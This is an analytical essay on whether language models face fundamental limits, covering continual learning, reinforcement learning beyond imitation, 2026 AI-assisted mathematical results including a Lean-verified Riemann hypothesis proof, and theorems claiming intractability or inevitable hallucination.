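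Such learning remains limited. On Continual Learning Bench, the best agents achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. A robotics benchmark of 25 November 2026, described in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, tested something closer to Patel's claim that a person can learn to operate any robot by remote control within hours. Nine language models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. After five practice runs per task, each model faced new rooms and lighting. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts and mastered a toy piano. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and all nine together put five dishes in a rack in 90 attempts. The overall results are impressive for models built around text, but without a comparison that omits the practice, we can't tell how much the models learned from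 it.

Much of Claude Opus 4.8's skill at short tasks evidently carries over to long ones, but not enough for dependable work. The model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, and completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take about 48 times as long. If a long task were just 48 short ones in a row, the model would complete about one in 6,000. None of the models whose results *OSWorld 2.0* breaks down by length completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes. The comparison between the two benchmarks is imperfect, since the long tasks also differ in kind and developers may have trained models on long tasks directly.

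There is much less evidence that training on checkable tasks improves uncheckable work, partly because such work is hard to score. Benchmark designers usually choose the parts they can grade. For example, Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 46% for Gemini 4 Argon on legal workflows, but following the right procedure is different from persuading a judge. A better experiment would train a model only on mathematics and code, then have it advise real clients and compare their results with those of clients advised by people. The experiment would take years because clients' results arrive slowly, which also makes it hard to train models on this work.

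Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel's December essay, argues that many copies of a model could learn quickly as a group even if each copy learned slowly. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 10,000 copies work at once, the group could collect enough in a tenth of the time a person would take. This requires a way to consolidate the copies' experience, and enough separate cases to learn from. Kokotajlo accepts that it would not work for winning a war, because there aren't 1,000 different wars to send copies to.

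Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general objection in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences of degree, and both abilities are improving.

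### Sutton and Javed's bigger world

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the mistake is separating training from use. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that researchers once didn't need the term "continual learning", because "all learning is continual". In their view, an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, observes what happens and keeps adjusting.

They support this with the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent must therefore rely on approximations, and an approximation that suits one situation will be wrong in another.

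A very small agent shows why this favours continuous learning. Suppose it can store only one number, which it uses to predict the price of a meal. It alternates between 100 days in a town where meals cost 10 euros and 100 days in one where they cost 20. The best fixed prediction is 15, with a squared error of 25 every day. If the agent instead moves its prediction halfway to the actual price each day, its squared error after changing towns is 100 on the first day, then 25, then 6.25, and averages only about 1.3 over the 100 days. The learning agent does better even though the price in each town never changes.

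A larger agent could store both prices and check which town it was in. A language model does something similar when it uses its context to work out what kind of problem it faces. So the hypothesis gives a good reason for an agent to keep adapting, but not for it to do so by changing its weights. The argument for changing them is stronger when the agent must learn more than its context can hold.

Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because any simulator leaves out most of the world. But an incomplete simulator can still be useful if real experience corrects it. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, and its taxis work on real roads.

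Their start-up, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning, remains coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Sutton says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The published experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether small networks could keep learning new tasks, not whether the networks remembered old ones.

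### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

A language model's pretraining text contains many records of people learning, such as students' questions and programmers' failed attempts. Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating such records.

A network could be trained to predict the moves of a chess program that improves by playing itself. From records of the program's first million games, the network could learn how the program played as a beginner and how it played by the end of those games. But to predict its play after ten million games, the network would have to work out everything the program would have learned in between, by carrying out the program's learning inside its own activations. Imitating the recorded moves would not give it those later discoveries. Similarly, a model might write like someone making progress in a new science without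 making any progress itself.

The best reply is a 2022 experiment in which Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried something close to this. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning programs improving at tasks such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved by trial and error with its weights frozen, and it needed less experience than the programs it had imitated. Imitation can therefore teach a learning procedure. But the tasks were simple and each had to fit in the context window, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn a profession this way.

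Language models also no longer learn by imitation alone. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning form a continuum, and that pretraining supplies a starting point for trial and error. Reinforcement learning might also produce a better way of learning within a session. Byrnes doubts that it would produce one comparable to the brain's, because people, not automatic searches, have designed every large-scale learning algorithm so far.

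### An obstacle or a higher price?

Where developers can copy a task and check the result, the data gap between models and people has mostly just made training more expensive. Coding is the clearest example, and computer use is beginning to follow. Developers can automate this kind of work without first finding the brain's learning principle.

More money does not solve the problem in politics, litigation or business, where useful experience is scarce and arrives slowly. A model would have to learn from a handful of cases, either in context or by updating its weights. Whether it can do so is still an open question under the working test. Learning in context works and has been improving, but experiments have covered only short periods and narrow tasks.

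Existing methods might improve sample efficiency by using more computation on each example. Models in the limited-data experiments reportedly needed one-fifth as much text, and planning with learned predictions brings large gains in games. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A run of that size would use more than 3,000 times as much computation as a person does in a lifetime. If extra computation can produce human-like learning, developers may already have enough, but no published method has shown that extra computation can do so in work as varied as a human job.

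## Can a model trained on human work produce ideas that are not in it?

A model could learn as quickly as a person and still never produce an idea that is missing from the human work it was trained on. Pretraining trains a model to predict what people have already written, so critics argue that the model can only recombine existing work.

### The recombination argument

A pretrained model generates text by sampling from probabilities learned from existing text. It may combine pieces that nobody had combined before, but the pieces and the ways of combining them come from the data. The model would assign a low probability to an idea that went beyond such combinations, so it would almost never write one.

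How much this claim rules out depends on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are words or rules of logic, it rules out nothing, because Einstein's papers also consisted of known words. The claim is more interesting if the pieces are concepts and techniques, but even then recombination can still produce much that is new. Someone who knew 10,000 techniques could choose five of them in about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways, and most of the difficulty would be in finding the few combinations that work.

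A model can also outperform the people it imitates. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When it strongly favoured its most probable moves, it played at about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out. The network probably reached that level without any idea that was new to chess.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

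The philosopher Toby Ord described a more demanding kind of novelty in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). Suppose weather stations stand on a straight road 10, 20 and 30 kilometres from a town. Estimating the temperature at 25 kilometres is interpolation, and at 40 it is extrapolation. Estimating it at a farm five kilometres to one side of the road is hyperpolation, because the stations' positions don't vary in that direction.

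Hyperpolation is hard because many answers fit the data equally well. Suppose the height of a building above a line on the floor is √(25 − x²) metres, where x is the distance in metres from the centre. The building could be a dome, with height √(25 − x² − y²) at a distance y to the side, or a tunnel with the same height at every y. Three metres to the side of the centre, the dome is four metres high and the tunnel is five. Measurements along the line would be the same for both, so an observer needs another principle to choose between them, such as a preference for symmetry, or a way to check the answer.

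Sometimes a principle settles the matter completely. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler studied the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

mostly for ordinary numbers s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part and so adds a second dimension. If the extended function must be differentiable, only one extension is possible. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a known series of exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is ½. This is the Riemann hypothesis.

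Ord suggested that current AI systems lack fundamental creativity largely because they hyperpolate poorly. This is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows which directions its training data cover. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, almost every new example lies outside the region spanned by the training examples. By that measure, even recognising a new photograph of a cat is extrapolation, so success on unfamiliar inputs is little evidence that a model can hyperpolate.

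### How reinforcement learning can go beyond imitation

Reinforcement learning supplies a way to check. After each attempt at a problem, a simple version of the algorithm changes the weights w in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x; w)

R is the reward for the attempt y, x is the problem, p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt, and b is the average reward on that problem. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, b is 0.01. The algorithm makes the successful attempt more likely with a weight of 0.99 and each failure less likely with a weight of 0.01. These weights do not depend on whether anyone has written something similar.

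AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that had a one in 10,000 probability under its model of human play. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but the difficulty of a fixed mathematical problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability. If every attempt fails, the reward minus the baseline (R − b) is zero each time and the model learns nothing.

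Training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a problem needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each in one attempt out of 1,000. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If an easier problem needs only one of the steps, the model will find that step after about 1,000 attempts, and training can make it routine. The harder problem then takes about 1,000 attempts.

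### Does it add abilities?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University challenged this account in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both had many. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

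Suppose, for example, that a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 1% chance per attempt on 90% of them. The base model would score 0.9% with one attempt per problem but 83% with 256, while the trained model would stay at 60%. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, and even narrows the range of solutions, but that training on a stronger model's solutions widens it.

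One objection is that a model can succeed by guessing when k is large. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. However, Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one sound solution to most of them.

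Other replies used longer or better-targeted training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved least where the starting model was already strong. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue reported that, in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of the necessary material.

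For long problems, the distinction between adding new abilities and making existing ones more likely matters less. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Suppose a proof has 20 crucial steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It would need about 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model succeeds in about 12% of attempts. The trained model can then find a proof that the base model could not find in practice, even though the base model could already produce each step.

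Yue's conclusion is close to Pachocki's view that later training draws out what pretraining supplied, though GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 suggest that later training can matter a lot. The evidence from 2026 is indirect, because developers haven't released the base versions of the models behind that year's mathematical results, and outsiders can't run the pass@k test without them. Outsiders can still check whether the finished systems produce something new, which is easier in mathematics than in most fields because experts know which problems are open.

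### From set problems to open ones

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch later found many errors in the benchmark and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Because the problems were unpublished, the model can't simply have copied the solutions, but someone already knew how to solve each problem.

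Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps in a database. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The claim proved false within days of Bloom's checking it, according to the design company ZURB's blog. The model had found existing solutions that the database lacked, which is useful but is what the recombination argument predicts.

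Stronger results followed in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, Astra produced proofs of further Erdős problems, and Bloom called the proofs "big news". They were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, from 1939, was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. For example, the inverse of (x, y) → (x + y², y) is (x, y) → (x − y², y). Mathematicians verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to Roytburg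 (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. However, a well-directed search can find a counterexample without producing an idea that anyone could reuse.

Claude's August result on the zeros of ζ(s) is better evidence of a new idea. An unreleased version of the model wrote a paper showing that a larger share of the zeros than previously known lie where Riemann predicted. TechSpot reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said the problem "was in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. His judgment counts for more than the fame of the problem because he could compare the argument with earlier work.

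On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes each as solving a well-known and important open problem, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) counts 706 significant results. One manuscript concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the statement that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edges of the strip known to contain them. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, did not follow the standard procedure. The release shows that models can solve many open problems, although not all 722 results have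 been confirmed.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On 20 November, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits the error of a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate of that count can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

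The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem in a simpler number system. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

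Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach. He saw how to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the corresponding situation for the real one. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about Stepanov determinants and ends on 16 November. So he seems to have built partly on another company's AI-generated mathematics.

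Instead of repeated zeros, Alpöge and Claude examined a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be. For a weighted sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. He calls this one of dozens of surprising contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

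Most of what outsiders know about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic and published the day after its stock market debut. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them relied on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Any judgement of who had which idea depends on his account, though the proof's correctness does not.

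### What the checks established

Lean's kernel, a small program with fixed logical rules, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people meant to prove. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, therefore describes four checks. Experts had examined the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

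Formal proofs show that two of those checkers can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. An undetected error is still conceivable, but it would have to escape all of these programs. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that a widely shared claim of a fatal flaw has not changed experts' minds. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, still listed the problem as open in late November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

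Mathematicians knew that the proof was valid before they knew why it worked. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code but withheld a machine-written English draft of more than 250,000 pages because it was unreadable. Terence Tao, also a Fields Medallist, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

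This may improve quickly. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that by 27 November, Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and that readable explanations were starting to appear. So most of the original's length was apparently unnecessary, and the proof may contain an argument that people can understand.

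In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. As Alpöge describes it, the proof fits the second possibility, because it applies Stepanov's method to the theory of highly symmetric functions. Mathematicians prize such connections, and nobody had made this one in 167 years, though a critic could still call it recombination.

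### Raw intelligence or expert guidance?

In a post quoted by Hindustan Times, Alexandr Wang of Meta takes the proof as evidence that models already have enough raw intelligence for nearly every major field. He writes that a lack of specialised knowledge, context and know-how held them back in other fields. He expects models to automate AI research soon.

Wang's inference depends on the assumption that difficulty runs along a single scale, so that a system able to solve the hardest mathematical problem could also do easier work in other fields. The best agents still fail more than half of the computer-use tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. Wang could attribute those failures to missing context and know-how, but if models lack an ability needed to acquire these on the job, then his "tactical constraints" include the disputed gap in ability.

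In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have achieved it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. If AGI had arrived, he says, nobody would have needed to guide it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess.

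The mathematician Steven Strogatz's comparison of Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse supports the point about guidance. But a model that needs an expert for the Riemann hypothesis may not need one for lesser problems. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old solved some combinatorial conjectures that same month with an AI pipeline on her laptop. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about law.

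A controlled comparison would help separate the expert's contribution from the model's. Several mathematicians of differing ability could work on the same open problems with copies of the same model, while other copies worked on them alone. Without such a comparison, the Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model could do together, but not how much of it the model could have done by itself.

### Does success with Lean favour symbolic AI?

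Marcus has long argued that neural networks must work with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules. He regards Lean and Mathlib, which contain more than two million lines of mathematics written over years, as the symbolic part of this success.

Exact checking was probably essential for a proof of this size. If each of 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would be error-free only about once in 24 million attempts. A checker catches mistakes as they occur, so the model can correct them before building on them. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors leaves out this kind of recovery.

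However, Lean's kernel doesn't suggest which steps to try. The ideas that Alpöge credits to Claude came from a neural network, and human mathematicians also use Lean to check their work. So the proof supports the claim that language models need exact tools for very long arguments, but not that they need symbolic machinery inside them. It also doesn't favour the limits view, because Lean dates from the early 2010s and developers already know how to connect a model to it.

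Marcus also applies the label "neurosymbolic" very broadly. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applies it to the coding agent Claude Code because its program contains hundreds of hand-written rules. By that standard, almost any model with ordinary software around it would qualify, and his position would be compatible with the engineering view.

His stronger point is that most fields have nothing like Lean. In November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, over about 400 million tokens, to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity. The paper may contain good ideas, but no program can certify them, and physicists were still contesting it at the end of the month. Even in mathematics, someone must confirm that the formal statement means what it is intended to mean. Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had checked this for a Lean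 proof, published on 23 November, that two classes of algebraic problems differ.

### Solving, choosing and inventing

In each of these mathematical results, the model worked on a question that people had already posed. Under the working test, solving such questions is an engineering gap wherever a program can check the answer, and in mathematics that gap has narrowed very quickly. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and inventing concepts for thinking about them.

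Choosing a problem requires a sense of what is both important and within reach. Before the announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days at a comparable level of effort. Claude answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, according to Zvi. Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed in October that a proof might come in 2050. Alpöge's judgement that the time was right was itself a contribution, because both Claude and Tao had misjudged how soon a proof could come.

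Open-ended research tests this kind of judgement more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few for a success rate, the papers' authors may have favoured their own approaches, and stronger models have since appeared. Still, the agents could write and run the experiments but, unlike in mathematics, they had no checker to verify whether an experiment answered the question.

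A new concept is harder to recognise, because its value becomes clear only when other people use it. In August, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). Maynard's comment that month suggests that Claude had at least produced a new idea within an existing branch. If mathematicians use the chain of theta lifts from the Riemann proof to solve unrelated problems, the chain will count as a concept that a model helped to invent.

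Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stricter test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, the result would be hard to explain as recombination of later work, provided that the training data contained no later text. A failure would be more ambiguous, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, and the model might fail for lack of data.

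## Does any proof show that the approach must fail?

If a model fails a test such as Hassabis's, a larger or better-trained one might still pass. A mathematical proof could rule out all such models, which would make the gap fundamental under the working test. Several theorems appear to do this, but each depends on assumptions that may not fit language models or the work people want from them.

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues on conceptual grounds, without a theorem, that neural networks can't become generally intelligent at any scale, partly because they are static and can't restructure themselves. This last reason applies less to a network whose weights keep changing as it works.

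### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make the strongest formal claim. They imagine an engineer who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

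Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and the examples come from a distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the maximum length of a situation in bits. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, it is 1%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The engineer doesn't even have to succeed every time, since a similarly small probability of finding such a program is enough.

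Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They state a theorem that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that merely looks human-like.

The proof shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a computer receives n-bit inputs with yes-or-no answers and must decide which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length beats random guessing by more than a tiny margin. In one version the margin is 1/2^√n, about one in a million for 400-bit inputs. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions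 in complexity theory.

Someone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. They would give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each input as a situation and "yes" and "no" as the only behaviours. They would test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. The method should eventually find a program that clearly beats chance if a perfect program exists, and can't find one otherwise. Solving Perfect-vs-Chance quickly would contradict Hirahara's result, so the fast method can't exist.

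### Whose behaviour does the theorem cover?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem but can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from in the proof. A method that learned human behaviour well might therefore fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The proof shows only that no method can learn from every such distribution, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions can't be learned.

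Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "AGI" with recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally show that no program can learn to classify these photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even show that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm. Examples of what people do might therefore include the outputs of almost any program. Guerzhoy answers that people mostly follow known algorithms, whose code may be in the training data, and that their written steps would make the task easier to learn. Neither a model nor a person could learn from data that left out essential information, such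 as the secret key to a code.

The argument still fails when restricted to distributions that a fast program can sample. This restriction excludes distributions that no realistic process could produce, but it allows encrypted messages and strings that no person would write. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the objection, which appeared in 2026 in the same journal as their theorem.

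Next-token prediction is also hard to reconcile with their reading. They apply the theorem to language as well as to cognition as a whole, and writing is a form of human behaviour. A token chosen at random from 100,000 would nearly always be implausible, while a language model usually picks one that a person might have written. The model easily beats chance, which is all that AI-by-Learning requires. One could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, but then it doesn't rule out success on situations as complex as those people face.

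### A hard problem that computers solve every day

A problem is intractable if no method solves every instance quickly, but the instances that matter in practice may still be easy. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets all of them. With 1,000 variables there are about 10³⁰¹ possible choices. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other seemingly intractable problems quickly.

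Yet engineers use SAT solvers every day to check chip designs and choose compatible versions of software packages, sometimes with millions of variables. The solver tries a value, works out its consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, records the cause so that it never repeats the mistake. This works because real designs have structure. Guerzhoy mentions a special case in which every condition contains only two variables. "A or B" then means that B must be true if A is false, so a program can solve every instance quickly by following these implications.

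Other instances remain hard. A child can see that 21 pigeons can't fit into 20 holes with one pigeon per hole, but the work a standard solver needs to prove it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Only studying the particular instances shows whether they are hard, and nobody has shown that learning human abilities is more like the pigeon problem than like a chip design.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the same critic uses human evolution to argue against intractability. If producing people who use language is intractable, and physical processes produced them anyway, then either problems like SAT have fast solutions or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This makes intractability less plausible, but the argument has a similar weakness. Evolution had to succeed only once, at one level of complexity, and it had billions of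 years and an entire planet. Its success doesn't show that a company could afford to repeat it.

### Must language models state falsehoods?

Ziwei Xu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore argued in 2024 that hallucination, the confident output of false statements, is inevitable. They treat a language model as a program that turns any question into an answer, and the truth as another computable function, f. They count any answer that differs from f's as a hallucination.

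Their proof lists the models as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and the questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. It then defines f so that the correct answer to q₁ differs from h₁'s answer, the correct answer to q₂ differs from the answers of both h₁ and h₂, and so on. Model h₅₀ can then get at most the first 49 questions right, and every model is wrong on infinitely many.

The function f depends on the list of models, and nothing in the proof suggests that it resembles medicine, law or any other subject people ask about. If f is fixed before the list of models, some program answers every question correctly, because f is assumed to be computable. Guerzhoy's objection to the intractability theorem has the same form, since both proofs replace the task that matters with one designed to be difficult.

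Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as an error because it differs from f's answer. If abstaining is allowed, a model can avoid all false statements by never answering. The theorem still applies to a model with a calculator or proof checker, since the two together are just another program. A database or a measurement can help because it supplies information about f. If people's answers are computable, the theorem applies to them too, so it doesn't distinguish a language model from a person.

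In 2025, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible with enough good training data. This is compatible with the proof that models must hallucinate on infinitely many questions, because those questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model could be wrong on every question longer than a billion words without any user noticing. How much data a real assistant would need is a separate question.

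Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a more practical argument in 2025. They compare generating statements with judging them. Suppose a model's own probabilities are used to sort a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each. Then, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

minus two terms that are usually small. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be false. One of the small terms depends on calibration, which here means that the probabilities the model assigns match how often things occur in its training data. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration.

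The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound depends on a quantity that developers can measure, unlike Xu's theorem.

It also has an exit, which Kalai and colleagues point out themselves. A system with a table of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would no longer be calibrated in the required sense, but users would hardly mind. They think later training fails to remove hallucinations partly because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. They propose subtracting points for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs three and abstaining scores zero, an answer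 with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

and guessing pays only when p exceeds 75%. Search also helps when it finds the answer, though a model still has to recognise when it hasn't. People are in much the same position. Someone who once glimpsed a stranger's birthday can look it up, guess or admit to not knowing.

### Gödel's theorem and the free lunch

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms covering basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers can't be proved from those axioms. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and that the mind therefore can't be a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument at length.

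The usual reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the axioms are consistent. To outdo a machine that described their own mind, mathematicians would have to know that the machine was consistent, which nobody is in a position to know. The machine could itself prove that the statement holds if its axioms are consistent. Language models and people both contradict themselves, so neither looks much like the consistent system in the theorem.

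Even if the argument holds, it applies to more than language models. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose suggests that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. If so, LeCun's and Sutton's designs would fail too, because they run on the same kind of computer.

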